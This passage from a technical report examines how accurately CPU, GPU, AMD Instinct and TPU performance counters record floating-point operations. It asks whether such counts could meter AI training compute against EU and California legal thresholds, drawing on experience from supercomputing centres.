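| Intel Nehalem-EX | 24,028,996 | 222,406 |
| Intel Core 2 | 23,200,000 | 0 |
| AMD Phenom | 15,800,000 | 0 |
| Intel Ivy Bridge | 5,434,935 | 26,195 |

The highest count is 16 times the lowest. Some events count instructions, while others count the smaller steps that a processor breaks them into. Some include any instruction that involves floating-point numbers, even if it does no arithmetic. The Ivy Bridge event covers only 64-bit numbers. The Core 2 and the Phenom each gave exactly the same count every time, but their counts differ by almost half, so a repeatable count can still be useless for comparing two chips.

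Repeatable counts can also be slightly wrong. When Weaver and colleagues ran SPEC CPU 2000 on a Core 2, each program's adjusted instruction counts stayed within 711 of their average, out of billions. But the counts differed by up to 0.6% from those of Pin, a tool that tracks every instruction in software. Weaver and colleagues did not fully explain these differences.

Someone who only needs a total can correct for interrupts by counting them separately and subtracting them. That doesn't help a program that has to stop at an exact instruction, such as rr, a debugger that records a program's run and replays it identically. *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (2016) reports that the count of retired conditional branches was the only counter on modern Intel processors good enough for rr. Even that counter skipped some branches inside VMware's virtual machines until users switched off the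 optimization responsible.

### Intel's floating-point counters

On Intel's Sandy Bridge processors, launched in 2011, the floating-point instruction counters went up when the processor issued an instruction, not when it retired. If an instruction's data had not yet arrived from memory, the processor rejected the instruction and issued it again later, sometimes many times, and the counter could count each attempt.

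The error grew with how often a program had to wait for memory. University of Texas at Austin's *Notes on the mystery of hardware cache performance counters* (2013) reports an error of a few percent for matrix multiplication, which reuses data already in the caches. For STREAM, a benchmark that works through long lists of numbers in main memory, the count was four to six times too high. The developers of PAPI, a library that provides a common way to read counters on many processors, measured errors of 1–2% for optimized matrix multiplication and counts 2.8 to 6.5 times the true value for STREAM.

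According to the Texas notes, a correction is unlikely to work because the number of repeated attempts depends on the clock speed, how long each memory access takes and how well the chip predicts which data the program will need next, among other things. A meter with this fault could count 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP as 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, just because a program was waiting for memory.

Intel first responded by disabling the floating-point events on Haswell, the generation after Ivy Bridge. The PAPI developers asked for replacements that counted instructions at retirement, and Broadwell, the next generation, has them. Intel's event list for Broadwell gives the number of operations that each count of these events represents, from one to eight. Instructions that multiply and add in one step count twice. The list also gives the reference numbers of known faults next to the events they affect.

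*Validation of hardware events for successful performance pattern identification* (Röhl, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a partial substitute for Haswell, an undocumented setting that counts calculations only if they use AVX, a newer set of instructions for arithmetic on several numbers at once. In short test programs that used only AVX, the average error was below 0.07% and the largest was 0.16%. In programs without AVX, the counter always read zero. Compilers also often insert an instruction that only moves data, which the counter included as a calculation. Its accuracy therefore depended on how a program was compiled.

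### Errors of method in security research

Security researchers have used counters to detect malicious programs, which often execute an unusual mix of instructions. *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 41 security papers that relied on counters. Only four acknowledged that counts vary between identical runs, and none tried to correct for it. The review also covered a separate group of 56 papers, mostly from other fields. Of those on subjects such as performance analysis, more than 45% advised against using counters.

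Das and colleagues found three common mistakes. Some researchers recorded all activity on a processor core, including that of other programs. Others separated the programs only when the counter triggered a reading, not each time the operating system switched between them, so they still counted other programs' events and missed some from the program they were measuring. Almost nobody corrected for interrupts or overcounting.

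The second mistake could have spoiled about 15% of the data for one malware sample, which went through 11,735 switches in a minute. When Das and colleagues saved and restored the counts at every switch, the average score of a system that sorted malware into families rose from 0.75 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. For one family it rose from 0.62 to 0.94. They also showed that a program can inflate its own counts to evade a defence that depends on them.

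Das and colleagues repeated some of the earlier accuracy tests on three newer Intel generations, Sandy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake, running each program 100 times. One program wrote a million bytes to memory with a single repeating instruction. They expected about a million retired instructions, but the counter showed 253.

Most of what they called a large undercount comes from a difference in definition. As Weaver and McKee had noted, processor manuals define a repeating instruction as one instruction, however many times it repeats. By that definition, the program contains only eight instructions. The operating system allocates memory in 4,096-byte blocks, and each new block causes a page fault that adds one to the count. A million bytes fill about 245 blocks, which brings the total to 253. A version that wrote two million bytes should give 8 + 489, or 497, which is what Das and colleagues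 measured. The counter was consistent, but anyone who had not read the definition would have thought it was wrong by a factor of 4,000.

### How the field responded

Researchers now have a fairly standard way to check a counter, which the Texas notes describe in seven steps: identify the exact processor model, find out which hardware event the software really reads, look up the manufacturer's description of it, check the list of known faults, run a simple program whose result can be worked out by hand, compare the count with the prediction, and decide whether the counter is close enough to be useful.

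LIKWID, a set of open-source tools that Röhl and colleagues used for their tests, makes the fifth step easier because it includes short programs in assembly language. Assembly language specifies the processor's instructions directly, so a compiler can't change the number of operations. Röhl and colleagues still warn that no major maker of x86 processors, the family that includes Intel's and AMD's, guarantees accurate or repeatable counts.

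PAPI offers ready-made formulas for common measurements. On Sandy Bridge, its formula for 32-bit arithmetic adds the scalar count, four times the SSE count and eight times the AVX count. The formula needs three counters, the most that are reliably free for PAPI to use. PAPI's developers warn users not to treat the result as an absolute measure of the work done.

Software can also count operations without hardware counters. Intel publishes a method for counting FLOP with a software emulator, for uses such as supercomputing prizes that require a FLOP rate. Pin works similarly. After Weaver and colleagues changed how it counted repeating instructions, its counts for their test program matched the expected values exactly. Following every instruction in software slows a program too much for a permanent meter, but it can provide a reference count.

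Some recent papers check counters before relying on them. *Fight Hardware with Hardware* (2024), on detecting attacks that spy on other programs through shared hardware, compared the counts for a prime-number program with those from a software model and used the results to choose stable events. *R5Detect* (2024) could not reproduce the overcounting on processors that use the open RISC-V design. By contrast, *HPCCFA* (2026) assumes that the same code retires the same number of instructions on every run, which Weaver and colleagues had shown to be false on most x86 processors.

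*SoK* (Zhu, Yarom and colleagues, 2024) reviewed proposals to use counters to detect the same kind of spying and concluded that most of the promising results are unlikely to hold up in realistic use. According to *CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), manufacturers still describe events vaguely. The CounterPoint software compares a user's model of a processor with the processor's counter readings and looks for hardware features that could explain any mismatch. On Intel's Haswell, by then more than ten years old, it revealed several undocumented features of the memory system. No study seems to have repeated the 2013 survey on current processors.

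### Which of these errors GPUs share

Interrupts matter much less on a GPU than on a CPU. A CPU's operating system interrupts programs many times a second, but a GPU kernel normally runs from start to finish unless several programs share the chip. Even a thousand interrupts a second would add only a thousand instructions to a count that grows by billions, and none of those would be matrix instructions. Interrupts have caused trouble on CPUs mainly for people who need exact counts, unlike a regulator with a 30% margin.

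Memory layout is also unlikely to affect the count, because a matrix kernel executes the same tensor instructions wherever its data is stored. Page faults can occur on GPUs, but they should not add tensor operations.

Unclear definitions are a problem for GPU counters too. Blackwell's separate "Tensor" and "TC" counters could mislead an inspector in the same way as the SSE events. GPU counters also share the problem of separating one program's activity from another's. A regulator who attributed all of a chip's DCGM readings to one model would make the first mistake on Das and colleagues' list.

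It is harder to tell whether GPUs share the Sandy Bridge fault. An SM starts an instruction only when a warp is ready, which should prevent most repeated attempts. But NVIDIA defines tensor activity by the cycles in which the pipeline was active, so a repeated instruction might count twice. The controlled tests of OFU don't resolve this, because they used matrix multiplication, on which Sandy Bridge's counters were also nearly right. The production jobs are better evidence because their chips spent much of their time waiting. Their average OFU and average MFU were almost equal, so a several-fold error is very unlikely, but an error of 10% could easily go unnoticed among the other differences.

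A laboratory could test for this fault by running two kernels that perform the same known number of tensor operations, one with all its data in on-chip memory and the other constantly waiting for main memory. If the counter totals matched, that chip would not have the fault. Intel's counters changed with almost every generation, so the laboratory would have to repeat the test on each new GPU model.

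## Can AMD, Google and other accelerators be metered in the same units?

The legal thresholds apply to a model, so a developer that trains one on both NVIDIA and other chips has to add up the operations from all of them. AMD makes this fairly easy, because some of its counters record matrix operations directly. Google's chips count matrix instructions, but most of the FLOP figures in Google's profiler come from the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. The makers of some newer designs reveal much less. According to *DFIT* (Alam, Hossain and Ahmed, 2026), the profilers for chips such as those of Cerebras and SambaNova show only overall utilization and timing.

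### AMD Instinct

AMD's Instinct GPUs have a similar layout to NVIDIA's. A compute unit (CU) corresponds roughly to an SM, and threads run in groups of 64 called wavefronts. Each CU has vector units for ordinary arithmetic and a matrix unit, which is AMD's equivalent of NVIDIA's tensor cores. The matrix unit executes matrix fused multiply-add (MFMA) instructions.

AMD's *MI300 and MI200 Series performance counters and metrics* lists counters for the matrix instructions issued, the cycles in which the matrix unit was busy, and the matrix operations themselves. The operation counters have separate versions for 8-bit integers, two 16-bit formats, 32-bit numbers and 64-bit numbers. They count in units of 512, so the conversion is short:

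FLOP = 512 × count

An inspector doesn't need to know the clock speed or the chip's peak performance. But AMD says preliminary validation of all the counters on the list is still in progress, and nobody appears to have tested them the way Pedersen and colleagues tested NVIDIA's.

The list has no operation counter for 8-bit floating-point numbers. AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*, which describes the metrics in AMD's kernel profiler, includes an 8-bit floating-point rate, but only for the MI300 series and later. It also says that some Instinct chips have no FLOP counters.

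AMD's developer tools for reading counters, the ROCprofiler family, normally record counts for each dispatch (one launch of a kernel). According to AMD's *ROCprofiler-SDK counter collection services*, kernel replay is still experimental.

For fleets, AMD offers the Device Metrics Exporter, which plays much the same role as DCGM. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* shows that it can report the matrix unit's percentage utilization (`GPU_PROF_TENSOR_ACTIVE_PERCENT`). It can also report totals of 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit operations, but not 8-bit operations. AMD switches these profiling metrics off by default. Operators should also switch them off whenever someone profiles an application, because the hardware supports only one profiler at a time. A meter that relied on them would have gaps, as DCGM does when it is paused.

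Metrics with similar names can measure different things on AMD and NVIDIA chips. AMD defines the exporter's `GPU_PROF_SM_ACTIVE` metric as the percentage of GPU time in which the chip processes vector instructions. NVIDIA's SM activity also includes time when warps are only waiting. On a chip full of stalled threads, NVIDIA's figure would be close to 100% and AMD's could be close to zero.

AMD SMI, AMD's library for managing and monitoring GPUs, is the counterpart of NVML. The exporter's basic activity figures are percentages of engine use, and Enskat and Wiesner's tests on an AMD chip showed that they have the same weakness as the nvidia-smi percentage. On a partitioned GPU, the exporter gives these figures only for the first partition.

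Many clusters may keep nothing better than such percentages. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* describes a monitoring pipeline that collects readings from NVIDIA and AMD GPUs every ten seconds. For both, it stores utilization, temperature, power and clock speed, but not matrix activity or operation counts. An inspector could use those records only to put an upper bound on the work done.

### How AMD counts an operation

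AMD's *Pipeline metrics* counts an addition or a multiplication as one operation and a fused multiply-add as two, as the NVIDIA formulas do.

Two other rules make AMD's count differ from the arithmetic the vector units perform. Some "packed" instructions add two pairs of numbers at once, but AMD counts them as one addition per thread, so their count is half the true figure. AMD also counts threads that a program has switched off, so a 32-bit multiply-add counts as 128 FLOP (2 operations × 64 threads) even if only one thread in the wavefront is active and the true figure is 2. Neither rule should matter much in AI training, where matrix units do nearly all the arithmetic.

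Integer arithmetic is a bigger concern. AMD counts an integer operation once regardless of the instruction, so an integer multiply-add counts as one operation rather than two. AMD gives this rule for the vector units. If it also holds for the matrix unit, a run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ integer operations, counted by the usual convention, would appear as 5 × 10²⁵.

AMD's utilization percentages need as much care as NVIDIA's. The kernel profiler calculates MFMA utilization as the matrix unit's busy cycles divided by all compute-unit cycles during the kernel, so it excludes time between kernels. If kernels run for 60% of a month and average 50% MFMA utilization, the matrix units are busy for 30% of the month. An inspector who applied the 50% to the whole month would overstate the work by two thirds.

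### The same multiplication on two chips

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in BF16, a common 16-bit format for AI training, requires 2 × 4,096³ FLOP, or about 137.4 billion.

On an NVIDIA chip, recent versions of Nsight Compute have a counter for tensor operations with BF16 inputs. In *Tensor Core Flops*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user could not find such counters in version 2025.2.1, and the answer showed them in version 2025.3.0. An inspector would have to specify the software version as well as the counter. AMD's equivalent is the BF16 version of the operation counter described above. Without padding, the readings would be:

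| | NVIDIA | AMD Instinct |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | `sm__ops_path_tensor_src_bf16_dst_fp32` | `SQ_INSTS_VALU_MFMA_MOPS_BF16` |
| Expected reading | 137.4 billion | 268.4 million |
| FLOP for each count | 1 | 512 |
| Total | 137.4 billion FLOP | 137.4 billion FLOP |

Both companies classify the work by the format of the inputs, so the result's 32-bit format doesn't move it into another category.

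This multiplication would also test the conversion factor. AMD says the counter records matrix multiply-add operations in units of 512, which could mean 512 FLOP or 512 multiply-adds (1,024 FLOP). The first is more likely because AMD gives the counter's unit as FLOP. If the counter showed about 134 million instead of 268 million, the right factor would be 1,024.

Padding would probably make each chip execute slightly more than 137.4 billion operations, so the two totals could differ by a few percent even if both counters were perfect.

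A continuous meter would more likely use busy time. The formula is the same as for NVIDIA's chips, with matrix-unit utilization in place of tensor activity and CUs in place of SMs, and busy time again doesn't show the number format. AMD's operation counters avoid that problem, so a rule for Instinct chips should use them where they exist.

### Google's TPUs

Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are AI chips that Google designs. Most TPU programs pass through a compiler called XLA, which turns a model into high-level operations, such as matrix multiplication, and then into machine instructions. Google's profiler for these programs is XProf. According to Google's conference presentation *XProf* (2026), the profiler collects compiler data, hardware traces and performance counters, so its displays can mix measurements with the compiler's calculations.

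The FLOP rates are such a mixture. *HLO Op Profile Tool*, documentation from OpenXLA, the project that maintains XLA, explains that XProf divides the compiler's count of an operation's FLOP by the time the operation took on the chip. If the compiler assigns 2 × 10¹² FLOP to an operation that takes 10 milliseconds, XProf will show 200 trillion FLOP/s. If the chip has to wait for data and the operation takes 20 milliseconds, the rate drops to 100 trillion.

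Multiplying either rate by its duration gives the compiler's 2 × 10¹² again, so the hardware contributes only the number of times the operation ran. A total based on these rates is therefore not an independent check on the developer's software. The same problem arises when a developer uses the MFU that training software reports in the European Commission's hardware formula.

The compiler's count doesn't depend on clock speed, and it should include recomputation, because the repeated work is part of the compiled program. But it can miss work in code that the compiler can't see into, such as the kernels developers write themselves for a TPU, which XLA treats as "custom calls". OpenXLA's *XProf Kernel User Guide* describes these as areas that typically remain "black boxes" in XProf's event tracing. The compiler's total for a program with many custom calls could be well below the work the program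 did, even if nobody intended to deceive.

The hardware evidence comes from the matrix multiply unit (MXU). OpenXLA's *Utilization Viewer* defines its utilization from two counts, the matrix instructions and the clock cycles. The unit can accept one instruction every eight cycles:

MXU utilization = matrix instructions ÷ (cycles ÷ 8)

If the counters show 500 million matrix instructions in 10 billion cycles, and each instruction takes eight cycles, utilization is 40%. To convert this to FLOP, an inspector also needs the size of the matrix unit. A unit with 128 rows and 128 columns of multipliers, each doing one multiplication and one addition per cycle, would perform up to 262,144 FLOP per instruction, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in total. The true figure would be lower if some matrices were too small to fill the unit, because the counter adds one for each instruction regardless of matrix size.

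XProf shows the MXU figure in its main summary and its Utilization Viewer, both of which cover only the period of a profile. The summary is limited to training runs, according to OpenXLA's *Overview Page*, and the viewer is so far available only in the experimental "nightly" builds.

Google's descriptions of XProf's most detailed view conflict. *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* (March 2026) says that the display of individual machine instructions gives exact execution times and utilization instead of static compiler estimates. *Unlocking TPU performance* (June 2026) says that the utilization tracks in that display come from static analysis. The two descriptions are compatible if XProf measures when a block of instructions ran and the compiler supplies what was in it. In that case, an inspector should treat the timing as hardware evidence and the utilization as a calculation.

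### Monitoring TPUs all the time

For continuous monitoring, Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library* reports two percentages. One of these, duty cycle, is the share of time the chip spent executing compiled programs, measured over five seconds by default. It resembles NVIDIA's GPU utilization and has the same defect.

Google's "TensorCore" is a whole processor that contains the MXU alongside units for ordinary arithmetic and for rearranging data, so TensorCore utilization is not as close to tensor activity as its name suggests. Google defines the metric as the percentage of operations that belong to the TensorCore, a definition too vague to let us convert the metric into FLOP.

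Google also samples it for only 10 microseconds in every second and does not let users change the rate. The samples cover 26 seconds of a 30-day month, which may still be enough for a good average. If the TensorCore were fully busy in 40% of the samples and idle in the rest, and the samples were independent, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points after a minute, 0.8 after an hour and 0.03 after a month. A training step that lasted exactly one second would make the average unreliable, because every sample would fall at the same point in the step. A step in rhythm with DCGM's rotating counters causes the same problem.

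XProf's hardware counters would make a better meter. Software can read them as often as once a microsecond, and Google says the profiler's overhead on the host computer is well below 0.3% for TPUs. A regulator could ask for short profiles at random times and multiply the average number of matrix instructions per second by the length of the run. XProf's always-on recording feature would not replace these profiles, because it keeps only about the last 90 seconds.

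The TPU monitoring library can report a fingerprint of the program on each core and an identifier for the current run, which would help a regulator count only one model's training. DCGM's readings don't show which program produced the activity.

### The closest equivalents to tensor activity

| Chip family | Closest equivalent | What it gives | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Tensor activity | Share of cycles | Number format only partly recorded |
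| AMD Instinct | MFMA utilization, or `GPU_PROF_TENSOR_ACTIVE_PERCENT` in the fleet tool | Percentage; separate counters give operations | Off by default in the fleet tool, which has no 8-bit total |
| Google TPU | MXU utilization | Matrix instructions as a share of the maximum | Only during a profile; needs the FLOP in each instruction |
| AWS Trainium | Not checked | Not checked | Vendor's Neuron counters not checked |
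| Intel Gaudi | Not checked | Not checked | Vendor's counters not checked |
| Huawei Ascend | Not checked | Not checked | Vendor's counters not checked |
| Cerebras, SambaNova | None identified | Overall utilization and timing | No known count of operations from hardware |

"Not checked" does not mean that the vendor lacks a suitable counter. Trainium may also have a second source of figures, since Google names it as an example of a chip that XProf can support through an interface for other manufacturers. FLOP rates from XProf would presumably depend on the compiler's count, as they do on TPUs. Huawei's Ascend matters most for an agreement between states, because any treaty that includes China would have to cover it.

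### Does FLOP mean the same thing on every chip?

The European Commission's hardware formula treats FLOP as a common unit, so totals from different chips can be added together. On this view, a regulator needs only a table of conversion factors, such as 512 for AMD's operation counter.

The argument against a common unit is that chip designs are diverging and "operation" no longer means the same thing on all of them. For example, FuriosaAI's RNGD chip uses tensor contraction as its basic step instead of ordinary matrix multiplication, and Etched's Sohu builds the transformer architecture into its circuits. Chips also store and move data differently, so two chips with the same peak performance can do very different amounts of useful work.

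A utilization figure measured on one chip can't be applied to another. *Benchmarking GPU and TPU Performance with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that training a graph neural network, a model that works on networks of linked items, used about 30% of a V100's peak FLOP/s but only 2.3% of a third-generation TPU's. On the TPU, a single data-gathering operation took 37.7% of the training time. A regulator who applied the GPU's percentage to the TPU would have overstated the TPU's total operations about thirteenfold. Utilization therefore has to be measured on each chip, but operations can still serve as the common unit, because a count of operations performed already accounts for the time a chip spends waiting.

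The argument about tensor contraction is weaker than it looks, because a contraction is still a sum of products. Multiplying a block of I × J × K numbers by a K × L matrix, for instance, takes 2 × I × J × K × L FLOP, the same as if the block were arranged as an ordinary matrix. A chip that does this in one step moves less data but does the same arithmetic.

Low-precision formats are harder to meter. FLOP still works as a unit in a narrow sense, because a multiplication is one operation in 4-bit or 16-bit, and the format only changes the conversion factor. The counters work less well, because NVIDIA's GPM has no separate metric for 8-bit floating-point work, AMD's fleet tool has no 8-bit total, and the TPU's instruction count does not identify a format.

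If the law is meant to capture how capable models are, precision matters. A 4-bit operation handles much less information than a 16-bit one, so equal FLOP totals need not mean equally capable models. Developers presumably use low precision where it does little harm to the model, and if so, those operations should count for nearly as much under the law. It is uncertain how far that holds at 4 bits.

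Weighting each operation by its number of bits would make it possible to calculate an H100's total from tensor activity and clock speed, without any record of the number format. One SM can perform 4,096 16-bit operations or 8,192 8-bit operations per cycle, and both come to 65,536 bits. But the EU and California thresholds don't use such a unit, and it would simplify metering only on chips whose speed doubles each time the number of bits halves.

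Chips with a fixed flow of data are difficult to meter for a different reason. Alam and colleagues explain that each processing element performs a fixed step, typically one multiplication and one addition, when its inputs arrive, and passes the result to its neighbours. The elements do not fetch a stream of instructions. FLOP is easy to define on such a chip, since every completed step is two operations, but it is hard to find a counter that records the steps.

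DFIT, Alam and colleagues' tool, works around this by labelling a program's operations during compilation and matching the labels to events while the program runs. It depends on what each platform releases, such as compiler files from Cerebras and runtime logs from SambaNova. Its overhead was between 3.53% and 13.62%, which is high for a permanent meter. Their third platform was Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for devices, so their remarks about limited access don't apply to the data-centre TPUs and their MXU counters.

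If the compiler fixes the schedule in advance, its operation count could be very accurate, perhaps more accurate than an estimate from busy time. But that count would describe the program the operator presented to the inspector. Without a hardware count, the inspector could confirm that the chip was busy for the expected time, but not that it was running that program.

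## What have supercomputing centres learned from measuring every job?

Public supercomputing centres have read the counters on whole machines during every job for more than a decade, without any action by users. They have found that continuous metering adds little overhead and that the hard part is keeping the record complete.

### How a centre meters a job

A supercomputer consists of many separate computers, called nodes. Users submit their jobs to a scheduler, which decides which nodes run each job and when. The centre meters the jobs by running a small monitoring program, called an agent, on every node.

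In September 2013 the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) began running an agent called TACC Stats on every job on two of its machines. *Comprehensive Resource Use Monitoring for HPC Systems with TACC Stats* (Evans, Barth and colleagues, 2014) describes the system. The scheduler starts the agent just before a job begins, and the agent sets up the CPU's counters and takes a first reading. It takes another every ten minutes and a last one when the job ends. The counters accumulate, so the difference between the first and last readings gives a total even for a job that lasts five minutes. A counter that reaches its maximum starts again from zero, but the counters TACC collects can do this at most once in ten minutes, so software can correct for it.

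The agent labels each reading with the time and job number and writes it to a file on the node. Once a day, the files move to a central store, where software combines them into one record per job. In 2014, Stampede, the larger source of data, produced about 2.5 gigabytes a day. The records feed XDMoD, a web tool that shows managers how people use a computing centre. Today's version can take readings more often. Open XDMoD's *SUPReMM architecture* describes agents that log every 30 seconds, with optional readings at the start and end of each job.

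The readings on Perlmutter don't include a job number, so Cankur and colleagues matched each reading to a job by comparing its node and time with the records of Slurm, the scheduler. This works well because Perlmutter gives every job whole nodes. Where jobs share a node, the analyst also needs a record of which GPU belonged to which job. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a system that uses such a record.

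Matching readings to jobs by time can assign readings near the start or end of a job to the wrong job. Perlmutter takes a reading every ten seconds, so a three-minute job has 18 of them, and one misplaced reading is almost 6% of its record. Late readings cause the same problem. Wassermann and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University tried collecting GPM metrics through nvidia-smi every 90 seconds and found that the values arrived one interval late. A job that started in the meantime would have been credited with the previous job's activity. Neither error matters for a training run of several months.

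Another TACC tool records the name of each program and a hash of its file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. This would help less with AI training, because many training jobs launch the same Python interpreter and would have the same fingerprint.

Centres differ in how often they read the counters. *Dynamic Model Specific Register (MSR) Data Collection as a System Service* (Bauer, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) describes a system on the supercomputer Blue Waters at the University of Illinois. *F-DATA* (Antici, Bartolini and colleagues, 2024) presents records from Fugaku in Japan, which keeps only totals for each job.

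| Machine | Chips metered | Interval | Published scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stampede | Intel CPUs | 10 minutes, plus start and end of job | About 2.5 gigabytes a day |
| Blue Waters | AMD CPUs | 1 minute | 27,648 nodes, about 93 gigabytes of raw counter data a day |
| Perlmutter | NVIDIA A100s | 10 seconds | 75,703 jobs in one month |
| Fugaku | Fujitsu CPUs | One total per job | About 24 million jobs in 38 months |
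| CLAIX-2023 (Aachen) | NVIDIA H100s | 1 minute | 208 GPUs for four weeks |

The overhead of monitoring is small on all the machines where researchers have estimated it. A TACC Stats reading takes about half a second, less than 0.1% of a ten-minute interval. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* describes the overhead of reading GPUs every second as negligible. Bauer and colleagues expected a minimal effect on Blue Waters, although they had tested the counter readings less thoroughly than the rest of their monitoring.

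### FLOP counts for whole machines

Monitoring agents on Blue Waters used performance counters to record retired floating-point operations. Bauer and colleagues compared five scientific programs there, each running on 100 to 144 nodes, and found that they ran at about 3% to 24% of the machine's peak speed. Two jobs with the same node count and run time in ordinary job records could therefore differ eightfold in FLOP.

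Fugaku has 158,976 nodes and no GPUs. Antici and colleagues calculated FLOP from two counters. One counts operations from instructions of fixed width, and the other counts operations from vector instructions as if each vector were 128 bits wide. Fugaku's vectors are 512 bits wide, so the formula is:

total FLOP = fixed-width count + 4 × vector count

A job with counts of 2 × 10¹⁵ and 5 × 10¹⁵ performed 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, because the second count is multiplied by four. Without that factor, the total would be 7 × 10¹⁵, less than a third as much. The counters run for the whole job, so there is no sampling error.

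Two later studies use the dataset without testing its FLOP counts. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026) uses only two of the results recorded after each job runs, its duration and exit status. *HPC Digital Twins for Evaluating Scheduling Policies, Incentive Structures and their Impact* (2025) uses job summaries and power readings to simulate scheduling. The size of the dataset is therefore little evidence that its FLOP counts are accurate.

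*System-Wide Roofline Profiling* (Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) analysed readings taken every second on Perlmutter in July 2024. It estimated that two thirds of the machine's FLOP were 64-bit, a third were 32-bit, and fewer than 0.1% were 16-bit. This split is uncertain because the tensor-core reading didn't show the number format, so the team assumed that all tensor work was 64-bit. Under that assumption, tensor cores accounted for half of the 64-bit operations.

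Assuming that all tensor-core activity is 64-bit work is reasonable for a machine that mostly runs scientific simulations, but a small error in that assumption would have a large effect on the estimate. At peak speed, an A100's tensor cores perform 16 times as many operations with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit numbers. If a tenth of the tensor activity was 16-bit work, the tensor cores performed 2.5 times as many operations as estimated (0.9 + 0.1 × 16). Austin and colleagues called their results preliminary.

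The two Perlmutter studies also differ on what limits the machine's speed. Austin and colleagues found that arithmetic was the limit in 54% of cycles and memory in the other 46%. Cankur and colleagues found that 88% of readings were memory-limited. The studies cover different months, but they also used different rules. Austin and colleagues combined all the number formats, while the 88% comes from 64-bit work outside the tensor cores. Similar counter readings can therefore lead to very different conclusions, so a regulator would have to publish its conversion rule along with its totals.

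### Gaps in the record

On Blue Waters, the centre's chosen events take up every available counter, so a user's profiler has to take some of them over, which leaves gaps in the centre's data. Before each reading, the monitoring agent checks whether the counter is still set to the expected event. If it isn't, the agent records zero for both the count and the setting. Analysts can tell these gaps from inactivity, which would show a zero count with a normal setting. After each job, the scheduler restores the counters for the next user.

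Perlmutter relies more on its users to pause monitoring. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), which runs the machine, monitors it with DCGM. NERSC's user guide *NVIDIA profiling tools* instructs users to pause DCGM on each of their nodes before running Nsight Compute and to resume it afterwards. Cankur and colleagues list the readings they removed but don't report how many were missing because of pauses.

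Other gaps come from faults. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) warns that missing DCGM data are not random. When a GPU becomes inaccessible, DCGM may keep reporting the others on the node and omit the missing one without an error. Suppose a node has four GPUs, all with a tensor activity of 40%, and DCGM loses its connection to one that is still working. The remaining readings still average 40%, so nothing looks wrong, but their sum is 25% too low.

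An inspector can detect this by comparing the number of readings with the number expected. For July 2024, Perlmutter's 1,536 nodes with four GPUs each should have produced 16.46 billion one-second readings. Austin and colleagues report about 16 billion, or 97%. The difference could come from rounding or from nodes that were out of service. For a legal total, the operator would have to report the exact number and explain any shortfall.

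Coverage figures can mislead if they count jobs instead of compute. *OmniPilot* (2026), a paper on choosing GPUs for language models, draws on a cluster that has stored statistics for roughly 92% of jobs. The other 8% could be a tiny or a large share of the cluster's compute. On Perlmutter, 85% of jobs used a single node, but the larger jobs consumed a disproportionate share of the machine. *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (2017) handles missing data better by weighting its charts of GPU use by node-hours and showing the hours without counter data as a separate category.

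Researchers also create gaps on purpose. Cankur and colleagues removed jobs shorter than three minutes, jobs with an average GPU utilization below 1%, and all jobs from staff accounts, because these were often tests or maintenance. They also removed impossible values, such as utilization above 100%, which made up less than 0.0001% of the records. These filters suit a study of how scientists use a machine, but a regulator could not use them, most obviously because everyone who trains a model at an AI company is staff.

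### Checking the figures

The simplest check is to run a program whose number of operations is known. Many centres use HPL, the benchmark behind the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. HPL solves a system of n linear equations, which takes about two thirds of n³ operations on any machine. A system of 100,000 equations therefore takes about 6.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

Bauer and colleagues ran HPL as an ordinary job on Blue Waters. In a small example, HPL reported 12.82 billion FLOP/s and the counters measured 12.9 billion, a difference of 0.6%. They attribute the gap to HPL slowing down slightly near the end of a run. They also checked the memory counters against the STREAM benchmark, and the results differed by 2.3%.

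HPL alone is not a sufficient check. It consists mostly of matrix multiplication, on which Intel's faulty Sandy Bridge counters were nearly right, so a centre that checked them only with HPL could easily have missed the fault. Stampede had Sandy Bridge processors, and Evans and colleagues saw floating-point counts wrong by an order of magnitude. TACC continued to collect the counts, but used them only as a rough sign that a program was using vector instructions and getting work done.

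Evans and colleagues also describe consistency checks between counters that should be predictably related. They call validation labour-intensive and never-ending. In 2014 they used only a small share of the data they collected, which they said was partly because they did not fully understand the counters.

### What centres do with the results

Most centres use the data to find waste. TACC's software tests every job overnight, and it found several jobs a day that left nodes idle. One user had been reserving seven nodes for a program that ran on only one. Staff contact the user before they change anything, because some people run programs inefficiently on purpose, for example to give each processor core more memory. In another case, a black hole simulation ran slowly because of its compiler settings and unnecessary file operations. After staff fixed these, its production runs took 14 hours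 instead of 19.

*Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) found that about three quarters of jobs on Polaris, a GPU machine at Argonne National Laboratory, used their GPUs for half of their runtime or less. Blue Waters staff used FLOP rates to diagnose failures. In four successful runs of one program, the rates were nearly the same on all 20 nodes, while in three failed runs they diverged.

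A relative figure is enough for all these purposes, but not for a legal threshold.

### Why a regulator can't copy the arrangement

A supercomputing centre owns the machine it meters, so it knows how many nodes there are and can work out how many readings to expect. On Perlmutter, administrators set the sampling interval and users cannot change it. A regulator would have to get the list of chips, the scheduler's records and the settings of the monitoring agents from the company it is checking.

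The centre's staff also write or choose the monitoring software. When TACC found that a counter was wrong, it could change how it used the data. On a company's cluster, the operator would normally install and update this software, and a regulator might not hear about a fault or a change.

Most importantly, a centre gains nothing by deceiving itself about which jobs waste its nodes. It does have some reason to overstate FLOP to look busy, since Bauer and colleagues collect the data partly because funders request system-wide figures. A developer near a legal threshold would want to understate FLOP instead.

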